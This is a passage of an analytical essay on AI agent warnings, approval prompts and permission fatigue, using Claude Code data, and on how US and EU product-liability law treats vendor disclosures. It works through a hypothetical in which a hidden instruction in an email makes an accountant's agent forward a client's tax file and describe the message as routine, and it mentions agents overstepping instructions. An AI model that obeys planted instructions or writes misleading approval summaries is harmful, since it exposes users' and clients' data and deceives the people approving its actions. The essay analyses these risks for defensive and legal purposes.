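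Auto mode's 89% also depends on the test. In an earlier evaluation, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully. It is an improvement for the many people who had stopped reading the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. One way to bypass them is to type the flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which means many of these users must have read the warning and gone ahead.

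Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its prompts for individual actions. They probably reject many plans over taste or technique rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people do read what the agent shows them when it asks rarely and the answer affects their work.

### Understanding and believing a warning

People can follow a warning they don't understand. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports on a redesigned Chrome warning that used a red lock and a yellow background to steer people towards the safe choice. More people made that choice, but they still had trouble understanding the threat.

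This works for a browser because it nearly always advises the user to leave the site. The right response to an agent's approval prompt is usually yes, but not always, so the user has to understand the proposed action to spot the exceptions. For a programmer, that can mean working out what a long shell command will do. An accountant may find it easier to judge a prompt that names an email's recipient and attachment, as long as those details are accurate.

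The approval request may be misleading. The law firm Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* points out that the agent often writes the request from the same context that produced the risky action. Suppose the hidden instruction in the accountant's mailbox also tells the agent to describe the message as "a routine reply to a client's tax query". The accountant could read and understand the request and still approve the theft. Shumaker recommends that the request show verified facts instead, including the exact recipient, file and effect.

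Anthropic similarly hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier that decides whether to block an action, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to make a bad decision. A person who reads only the agent's summary could be misled in the same way.

Whether users believe a warning is harder to measure. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that users clicked through ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt suspect this happened because Chrome also showed the warning when a well-known site accidentally loaded a malicious advertisement, and people trusted the site over the warning. Agent vendors create a similar problem when they warn that an agent might follow a stranger's instructions while selling it as something to trust with one's email. Users then see the agent handle hundreds of messages without incident, as they probably would even if the risk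 were unacceptably high.

Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In several of Akhawe and Felt's comparisons, Linux users and people testing early browser versions bypassed warnings more often than others. They may have been overconfident, or may have judged correctly that they could handle the risk.

Shorter documents should at least be easier to understand. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact report and others from a short card with the main risks and benefits. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is a good reason to give a firm's decision-makers a card, but writing a better email about a system's risks doesn't show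 that someone would use the system more carefully.

### Advice to keep watch

Users who follow the advice to watch an agent for suspicious actions must do much of the work they hoped to avoid. Anthropic called its original default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and conceded that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open in parallel and checks in when necessary. Another customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight.

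Suppose the accountant's agent handles 20,000 emails a year and the accountant spends 15 seconds checking what it did with each. That takes 83 hours a year, or about two working weeks. If sorting an email by hand also takes 15 seconds, the agent saves no time. If the accountant checks one email in twenty, checking takes about four hours, but the accountant will miss a single malicious forward 95% of the time. Even if the accountant finds it, they can't recall an email that has already reached the fraudster.

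Some people do find a workable way to supervise agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. This seems reasonable for a coding agent, whose mistakes often remain in files that the user can inspect and restore. It suits email less well, because a single wrong action can be quick and irreversible.

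Advice that a user can follow once is much more practical. An accountant can limit the agent to a single folder or a few approved websites, and the protection stays in place without further attention. The exception is advice to keep financial documents out of the agent's reach, because an accountant's agent needs them for most of its work.

Clearer wording may not settle this kind of trade-off. In *When Disclosure Works Too Well*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler had more than 3,500 participants choose among $100 gift cards with different fees and waiting times, and participants received the card they chose as part of their pay. Highlighting the key terms reduced mistakes for everyone when one card was clearly the best. When participants had to choose between quick access and low fees, the same highlighting led better-off people to choose the cheaper card, while people under financial stress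 became more likely than others to choose the expensive card they could use at once.

Time pressure might have a similar effect on agent users, although the experiment did not test it. An accountant with a filing deadline tomorrow gets the agent's benefit immediately, while the risk is distant and falls mostly on the client.

### The case against disclosure, and its defenders

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think anyone should expect results like these. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they argue that laws requiring companies to disclose information have failed "time after time", and that nobody can fix them. People dislike complex text and struggle to understand it. Those with less expertise supposedly need the information more, but they are less able to use it. Simplifying a disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because it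 still competes with all the others for attention.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare the public's attention to a common pasture, which each lawmaker uses for another disclosure without considering how much the others have already used. Their example is a mortgage. The US consumer finance regulator designed a much better loan form, which did well in experiments, but at a real closing borrowers receive at least 50 forms, often more than a hundred pages in total.

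But governments don't require most agent warnings. The legal scholar Eric Orts objects in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that Ben-Shahar and Schneider confuse information that governments require with boilerplate that companies write to protect themselves. He credits disclosure laws with some successes, such as fuel economy labels and financial reporting, and adds that having to produce the information can lead a firm to examine its own conduct. But Radin (2014) points out in *Less Than I Wanted To Know* that consumers have the same trouble with text that firms write voluntarily, and firms take advantage of it. Repealing disclosure laws would not protect those consumers any better.

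The criticism applies to agent warnings, but the proposed remedy mostly doesn't, since there is little to repeal. Accumulation is also easier to fix here than in a mortgage, because an agent vendor controls nearly every prompt and warning in its product, while no single agency can remove forms from the borrower's stack. If approval prompts for harmless actions leave users too little attention for a dangerous one, the vendor can remove those prompts, which is roughly what auto mode does.

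In *TMI?*, Bubb accepts much of the criticism but rejects the conclusion. In his view, Ben-Shahar and Schneider show that disclosure is bad at improving careful, deliberate decisions, but their main criticism does not apply to disclosures meant to influence people through quick, intuitive reactions, such as Chrome's red lock. He wants researchers to test each disclosure with no presumption for or against it. The Claude Code experiment is a useful example of such a test, even though the disclosure failed.

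### What disclosing does to the discloser

A warning can also change how the company that issues it behaves. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), who support disclosure, conclude in their review *Disclosure* that it often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect on those who provide it, "sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse". For instance, they expect calorie labels to change what restaurants serve more than what customers order.

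The best-known evidence that disclosure can make things worse is an experiment in Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who saw it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and they gave inflated advice. They inflated it further when the experimenters told the estimators about this incentive. The estimators then discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra inflation, so they ended up worse off than if they hadn't been told. One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have been honest about a conflict of interest feel entitled to act on it.

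Agent vendors may not behave like these advisers. The advisers disclosed a motive, whereas a vendor discloses a hazard, and everyone already knows that the vendor wants to sell the product. A vendor also has a reputation to protect, which the advisers did not, and has to face customers, journalists and possibly courts after something goes wrong. Responsibility within a company is also divided, and the people who write the support page may have no say in when the product ships.

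Anthropic published the attack success rate for its browser extension, kept the pilot small and went on reducing that rate. This looks more like the opposite of moral licensing, in which a vendor releases a less safe agent because it has warned people. Loewenstein and colleagues call this kind of improvement after disclosure the "telltale heart effect". But Anthropic might have done the same without publishing anything, and one company that discloses an unusual amount is weak evidence about the others.

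The estimators' mistake probably applies to agent warnings better than the advisers' does. The estimators knew they should discount the advice, but not by how much. A user who learns that safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" is in much the same position and could easily adjust far too little.

### Organisations that read the warnings

An organisation can employ someone to read risk disclosures. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an observation that the US rule requiring employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to have changed employers' decisions more than workers', and to have had more effect where a union could interpret the information. A security team or a law firm could interpret agent warnings in the same way. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happens, because organisations often repeat a vendor's warning without changing their plans.

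Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, posted in August 2026, mostly condenses Anthropic's advice. The college advises staff and students to keep financial records out of connected folders, watch what Claude is doing, and remember that they are "responsible for anything Claude does on your behalf". It adds a link to its data sensitivity rules and suggests consulting the data's owner where appropriate. Those additions might narrow what people do with Cowork, but the page doesn't restrict who may use it. Dartmouth also repeats Anthropic's sentence about responsibility as its own advice, and staff and students may trust the college more than the vendor.

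Under the University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance on agents, a security team reviews every use in which a vendor gets access to university data. It repeats the review when the use changes significantly or the product changes, particularly if there is a new model. The team may recommend against using an agent at all, which could stop a deployment. Repeat reviews are much more useful than a single review when a vendor rewrites its support pages and defaults every few months, but they are also much more work.

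Minnesota also gives priority to vendors that document their security and communicate their risks, so a candid warning can help sell an agent there. This partly offsets the commercial penalty for publishing attack success rates, as long as reviewers read the rates rather than just check that they exist.

Lawyers' guidance ranges from adding controls to delaying adoption. Shumaker assumes that companies will use agents and advises them to add prompt injection tests to vendor reviews, restrict each agent's access and require separate human authorisation for payments and external disclosures. An article on LLRX, a web journal about law and technology, says lawyers can hold off on adopting the most powerful agents for this year or even longer, and should limit any experiments to bounded, reversible tasks. It quotes vendors' own warnings, including Anthropic's advice against using Claude in Chrome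 for sensitive information, and questions whether it is wise to trust a law practice to such software.

The vendors' warnings carry weight in the LLRX article because they count as an admission. A lawyer might dismiss a critic's claim that agents are unsafe, but would find it harder to dismiss the same claim from the manufacturer. The article also relies on OWASP, a security organisation, and on a report by five governments' cybersecurity agencies, so it might have reached the same conclusion without the vendors. Its advice to delay also does not establish that any firm waited.

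The effect of vendors' warnings is also hard to separate from other influences when companies follow the most drastic advice. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Its concerns included prompt injection, which vendors had disclosed, but outside researchers had also demonstrated attacks on these browsers by then. If a company followed Gartner's advice, the vendors' warnings may have been a small part of the reason.

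An insurance exclusion gives a deployer a financial reason for caution even if nobody there has read the vendor's support page, but it may also leave no insurance money for the people the agent harms. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These apply to generative AI broadly, whatever a vendor has disclosed about its agent. For the stolen tax file, an accounting firm would more likely claim on its cyber or professional liability policy than on its general liability policy. Shumaker notes that cyber insurers may examine a company's access controls in a coverage dispute, so a firm that ignored the vendor's advice to limit the agent's access could have trouble getting that claim covered.

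The clearest example of a narrower deployment comes from Anthropic's marketing. Its customer story about auto mode describes a company whose engineers hated approving each action, but whose security and legal staff considered skipping permissions altogether too dangerous to allow. One engineer began building a tool that would send sensitive actions to a person for review, and dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. The story doesn't reveal whether Anthropic's warnings influenced the decision to forbid skipping permissions or whether the staff had reached it on their own.

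Adoption elsewhere has been quick. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By the vendor's figures, an administrator who holds back because of a warning gives up a gain of roughly that size to avoid a loss whose probability nobody has published.

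### Settings that do the work of a warning

Microsoft released its experimental agent features for Windows turned off by default, which protected even people who had not read, understood or believed the warning on its support page. If few administrators turn the features on, that is not evidence that the warning deterred them, because most would have left the setting alone anyway.

People tend to leave default settings alone. Firefox's SSL warning included a preselected option to remember the user's exception permanently. Getting past the warning took three deliberate steps, yet only about a fifth of the people who did so deselected the option.

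People are much less likely to keep a default that repeatedly interrupts them. Claude Code's original setting repeatedly asked for approval, and the share of users with their own rule for skipping prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. By contrast, people who leave Microsoft's setting switched off lose only the features it enables.

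Some protections are hard for users to bypass. In Akhawe and Felt's study, 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings could not be bypassed at all, partly because Google had built in stricter rules for sites such as PayPal. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A similar rule for client tax files would have stopped the accountant's agent if the automated check had recognised the file, whether or not anyone had read about prompt injection.

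Such rules sometimes block legitimate work, such as when an accountant needs to send tax files to someone outside the firm. They also let the vendor decide how much protection users get, and the vendor can change it later. In August, Dartmouth advised using manual approval in Cowork for sensitive accounts and actions that are hard to undo. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so people on those plans who want manual approval may now have to select it themselves. Anthropic promised to email administrators at Enterprise customers before changing their default, which gives a large accounting firm a chance to object, but an accountant working alone on a Pro plan has no administrator to do that.

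## When a warning defends a vendor against a product-liability claim

A warning that few users read can still help the vendor in court. If the accountant sues over the forwarded tax file, the vendor's lawyers will point to the support page and argue that it described this attack. How well that works depends on what defect the accountant alleges and whether the case is in the United States or Europe.

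US product-liability law comes mostly from state courts and varies by state. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 2, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. Lawyers call this liability "strict", meaning that the injured person need not prove carelessness, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how courts have drifted towards a negligence standard for designs and warnings. In those cases, the injured person must show that the seller did not use a reasonable alternative design or gave an inadequate warning.

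### Whether an agent is a product

Section 19 of the Restatement defines products as tangible goods, plus items such as electricity when their distribution and use are similar, and it excludes services. The accountant's agent looks like a service because it runs on the vendor's servers, the accountant pays for it monthly, and the vendor changes it without asking. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). But the vendor also supplies one standard design to many people who can't inspect it or negotiate changes, which is much of the reason courts first made manufacturers liable.

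The most detailed ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbot characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they amounted to a legal claim. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She allowed the claims for design defect and failure to warn to proceed.

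Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled before she reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so no jury tested the facts and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman raised the possibility on his blog that interim wins like this one give plaintiffs "false hope".

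Conway's distinction between design and expression should be easier to apply to an agent than to a chatbot. Courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products, for example in a case about *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But the accountant is complaining that the software sent a file to a stranger, not about anything it wrote. A closer comparison is *Brookes v. Lyft*, one of the cases Conway relied on, in which a Lyft driver hit someone who alleged that the driver's app was distracting. A Florida trial judge held at summary judgment in 2022 that the app was a product for those claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a wider tendency for courts to ask whether a design behaves like something product-liability law already regulates.

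*Garcia* also matters to vendors that build on another company's model. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in integrating it. If that reasoning holds, the accountant might be able to sue the model's developer as well as the vendor. Supplying a model that works as intended would probably not be enough, though.

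Courts in the newer cases have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The Superior Court's order of 3 February in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought suits against OpenAI, twelve by National Law Review's count, before one court in San Francisco. The order concerns how the cases proceed, not whether ChatGPT is a product. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal suit from going forward, but that ruling did not find that ChatGPT is a product or that it is defective. In May 2026, Google moved to dismiss a suit over its own chatbot, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product-liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

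A vendor that wins this argument can still face a negligence claim, which does not require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, a verdict discussed in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Legislatures could also end the dispute. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. A careful warning would protect a vendor much less under that rule. The bill was in committee in mid-November 2026, and whether it would cover an agent that sorts email depends on how broadly courts read "chatbot".

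### The steps of a failure-to-warn claim

If the agent is a product, it is defective under section 2(c) when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product "not reasonably safe". Vendors publish pages about prompt injection, so they would struggle to deny that it is foreseeable.

Sellers do not have to warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known, such as that a kitchen knife cuts. One practical reason, according to the Restatement's official comments, is that warnings about obvious risks lead people to ignore other warnings, much as harmless approval prompts seem to do in Claude Code. Most users probably know by now that AI makes mistakes, but the accountant could fairly say it was not obvious that a line invisible to a human reader can make an agent send files to a stranger. That argument will weaken as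 the attack becomes better known, and sooner for a security engineer than for an accountant.

Courts next consider whether the warning was adequate. They have no formula for this, and look at what the warning contains, whether its readers can understand it, how forcefully it states the danger, and who those readers are likely to be. The legal scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski want a stricter test, in which the plaintiff must propose a "reasonable alternative warning". A reviewer on the law site Jotwell supports them, writing that the present standard has "bedeviled" courts. The accountant could meet the stricter test fairly easily, perhaps by proposing one sentence on the screen where users connect a mailbox: "Hidden text in an email can make this agent send your files to someone else."

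Sometimes a seller can rely on somebody else to pass the warning on. Drug companies, for example, usually warn the doctor rather than the patient. For other products, relying on an intermediary must be reasonable given how serious the danger is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and how easily the seller could reach the user directly. A vendor that sells to an accounting firm with its own security team has a decent argument that warning the team was enough. The argument is much weaker for a six-person firm whose administrator is whoever set up the account. Agent vendors can also reach users directly more easily than most sellers, because they control the screen users are looking at.

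Finally, the accountant must prove causation by showing that an adequate warning would have prevented the loss. Anyone can claim afterward that they would have paid attention to a warning, but many states help plaintiffs with a "heeding presumption." ALFA International's *What is the "Heeding Presumption" in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* explains that once a plaintiff offers evidence that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate one. The seller then has to produce evidence to the contrary.

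The presumption that a warning would have worked is doubtful as a prediction of behaviour, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The better defence is that it gives sellers an incentive to warn. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, a law review article written while the Restatement was still in draft, criticises the draft for requiring plaintiffs to prove that a warning would have worked. Most courts at the time presumed this, and the article argues that without the presumption sellers would have too little reason to warn about risks they cannot remove.

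Agent vendors are unusually well placed to rebut the presumption that a user would have heeded an adequate warning. A ladder manufacturer doesn't know whether a buyer read the label, but an agent vendor may have a log of every prompt a user approved and how long each approval took. If the user approved 400 prompts in a row, each within a second of seeing it, a jury may doubt that a better warning would have changed the 401st approval.

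Florida law gives vendors two further defences, which Conway set out in *Garcia*. A plaintiff who did not read the product's warning, or who already knew the risk, cannot show that a flaw in the warning caused the injury. Conway let Garcia's claim proceed because Garcia did not have to plead a history of heeding warnings and had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers.

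### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that a plaintiff bringing a design claim under section 2(b) must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident, not just criticise the existing design. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this test to AI and treats the availability of a less risky architecture as evidence of a defect. The requirement also varies by state. In Minnesota, a plaintiff does not initially have to prove a feasible alternative, according to Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*. Some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

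Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and may not leave a significant part of the risk in place and warn about it instead. The reason given is that users may never receive the warning, may be inattentive, or may have little motivation to follow it. In one of the comment's examples, a worker on a garbage truck loses his balance and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck carries a large red warning to keep hands and feet away, but he may still argue that it needed a guard, because a warning can't stop someone from slipping.

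This reversed the position of the previous Restatement, of 1965. Under that version, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. The Texas Supreme Court chose the newer rule in 1998, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez*. A mechanic was injured when a tyre exploded as he tried to fit it to a wheel of the wrong size, which a prominent label on the tyre warned against. The court upheld his award because the jury could find that a safer tyre design was available.

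Comment l also favours vendors when no safer design is reasonably available, because an adequate warning will then normally be enough. Vendors therefore have good reason to emphasise that nobody has solved prompt injection. But the accountant need only show that some reasonable change would have kept this file from leaving, not that the vendor could have made the model immune.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes changes of that kind. In one of its cases, a user authorises an agent to arrange access to the Davos conference, and the agent commits the user to a major sponsorship payment. The paper proposes requiring a "verification gate" before financial commitments. A court could check whether such a gate existed by examining the agent's code, logs and interface. An expert witness could establish this much more easily than explain why a model followed one sentence and not another.

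Vendors may reply that anyone who ignored the support page was misusing the product. Misuse is an established defence, which In Compliance Magazine traces to the 1960s, but it is weaker when the seller could foresee the misuse. A vendor that advertises an agent for email can foresee that people will use it on email containing other people's secrets.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The closest comparable case to reach a jury involved a car that did part of the driving and a manufacturer that told drivers to stay attentive. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The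 crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla had warned drivers, in the owner's manual and on the car's screen, to keep their hands on the wheel and remain in control. Anthropic similarly reminds users that they remain responsible for what Claude does. Tesla also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla's marketing had undermined its warnings. Their lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. They also argued that Tesla could have monitored drivers more closely and kept the system from running on roads it was not intended for.

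The jury considered both the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims and found for the plaintiffs on 1 August 2025. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Compensatory damages came to about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, made up of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

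The warnings may well have reduced Tesla's share of the fault, since a driver who has agreed to watch the road looks more at fault for searching for a phone. But they did not defeat the claim or prevent a punitive award nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

That award could still be overturned on appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and presents its coalition's argument that the verdict wrongly imposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)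 stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken Tesla's side as well. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he joined Alabama and Georgia in asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million based on Tesla's share. Uthmeier had sued OpenAI weeks earlier, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product (Stan 2026, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so he evidently does not think every maker of partly autonomous technology deserves the same protection.

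If the Chamber's argument succeeded, an agent vendor could say that it need not adopt a safeguard until most of its competitors have. This would help little with approval prompts, because the large vendors already offer them. It would help more with newer protections, such as automated checks on outgoing files.

### The accountant's claim in the United States

Suppose the accountant works alone, repays the client's $18,000, and sues the vendor for that amount. The vendor's support page is much like Anthropic's page for Claude in Chrome.

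The accountant has a reasonable chance of showing that the agent is a product, at least in a court that follows *Garcia*, because the harm came from how the software worked. The danger was foreseeable and not obvious.

The support page is the vendor's best evidence that its warning was adequate, because it names the attack and warns against this use. But if the accountant connected the mailbox through a screen that mentioned only "elevated risk", a jury could decide that the vendor put the useful warning in the wrong place. The vendor's advertising could further weaken its defense if it showed the agent clearing an inbox.

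Causation is harder for the plaintiff to prove, particularly in Florida. An accountant who read the warning page used the agent knowing the risk, and one who didn't read it can't easily complain about its wording. The accountant who didn't read it can instead argue that the vendor failed to deliver the warning, since people can't be expected to read what they had no reason to look for. Courts in several states accept that argument from plaintiffs who never read the label, but the accountant would still have to overcome any evidence in the vendor's logs that they saw the warning.

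The design claim avoids most of this, and the support page does little to defend the vendor against it. The accountant must show that an alternative design would probably have prevented the loss. The obvious candidate is an approval card before each email, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that a card would probably not have prevented it. If the agent did show a card and the accountant clicked "Allow", the accountant cannot make this argument at all. An automated check is a better candidate, because Anthropic's stopped most of the dangerous commands in that experiment. Those were programming commands, not emails, so the result would not transfer neatly, but it favors the accountant under the "more likely than not" standard. The vendor would answer that such a check also stops legitimate emails, and a jury would have to weigh that drawback against the protection the check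 provides.

Even a winning claim might bring in little, because the warning also affects the accountant's share of the blame. California courts reduce damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. In Florida, since 2023, a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault in a case of this kind recovers nothing. If a jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the user, as the *Benavides* jury did, the accountant would receive about $5,900 in California and nothing in Florida. To argue for that split, the vendor would rely mainly on its advice to keep sensitive files away from the agent, however impractical that advice is.

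Whether the warning is a defense may not matter, because the accountant has lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, product-liability law generally compensates financial losses only when they result from injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. Section 21 of the Restatement includes this limit in its definition of harm. The usual justification is that buyers and sellers can divide purely financial risks by contract, and that liability for every financial consequence of a defect would have no natural end. Florida's Supreme Court limited the rule to product-liability cases in 2013, but it still covers the accountant's claim, which is a product-liability claim.

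The tax file is still in the mailbox, undamaged, which weakens any argument by the accountant that the loss was damage to "other property". The accountant lost the file's secrecy, and then $18,000. Because the rule depends on the kind of loss alleged, a judge can apply it on a motion to dismiss, before anyone has taken evidence about the support page or the design. The vendor would then win without relying on its warning.

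The result changes if the loss is physical. Suppose the same agent also controls the heating in the accountant's house, and a hidden instruction in an email makes it switch the heating off in January. The pipes burst and the ground floor floods. A house is plainly other property, so the economic loss rule no longer blocks the claim, and a court would have to decide the arguments about warnings and design on their merits.

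### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission formally withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, so the directive is now the main EU-wide route to compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by AI.

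The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an agent. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can count as a new product and bring it under the directive. For agents that gain new powers every few months, there may be much argument about which updates are substantial.

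Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country missed the deadline, the accountant would have to rely on its existing law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

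Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how many such requirements an agent can trigger, among them rules on cybersecurity and human oversight. The agent's provider and the model's provider may have different duties. The directive lets an injured person seek compensation from the maker of the whole product and, in many cases, from the maker of a defective component too.

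A warning is part of a product's presentation, so a European court would look at the support page. But under the directive's recitals, which guide judges in interpreting it, warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a tired accountant approving the fortieth prompt of the afternoon is a similar case.

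Two other provisions limit what vendors can do with their disclosures. Article 15 bars contracts from excluding or limiting liability to the injured person under the directive, so neither a liability cap nor a sentence making the user responsible would work. Under Article 13, liability is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a cybersecurity weakness, as the recitals note, so a vendor could not reduce its share by blaming the author of the malicious email. The vendor could still ask the court to reduce or refuse compensation because the injured person was at fault, and a clear warning that the accountant had read and ignored would support that argument.

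The accountant would also find it easier to prove the claim. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. An outsider trying to show why a model acted on a hidden sentence seems to have a strong case for that presumption.

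But the claim for $18,000 would probably fail in Europe too. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, which excludes an accounting firm organised as a company. An accountant working alone qualifies, but the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely financial loss and privacy infringements are not enough on their own for liability, and leaked data is distinct from destroyed data. The accountant's loss is purely financial, and the file was leaked, not destroyed. Data-protection law may offer a separate remedy, mainly to the client.

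So the European rules on warnings, although much less favourable to vendors, would make no difference to this accountant. They would make a difference in the case of the flooded house, provided the agent fell under the new rules, because the house is not used exclusively for work and damage to it therefore counts. If the agent had instead deleted everything on the accountant's laptop, the loss of the family photographs would count but the loss of the client ledgers would not. Even the claim for the photographs would be worth little if there was a free backup.

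In either system, the accountant's remaining claim for the $18,000 is likely to be for breach of contract. Article 15 would not stop the vendor from relying on the liability cap in its terms of service, because it bars contractual limits only on liability under the directive.

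## How terms of service move losses to users

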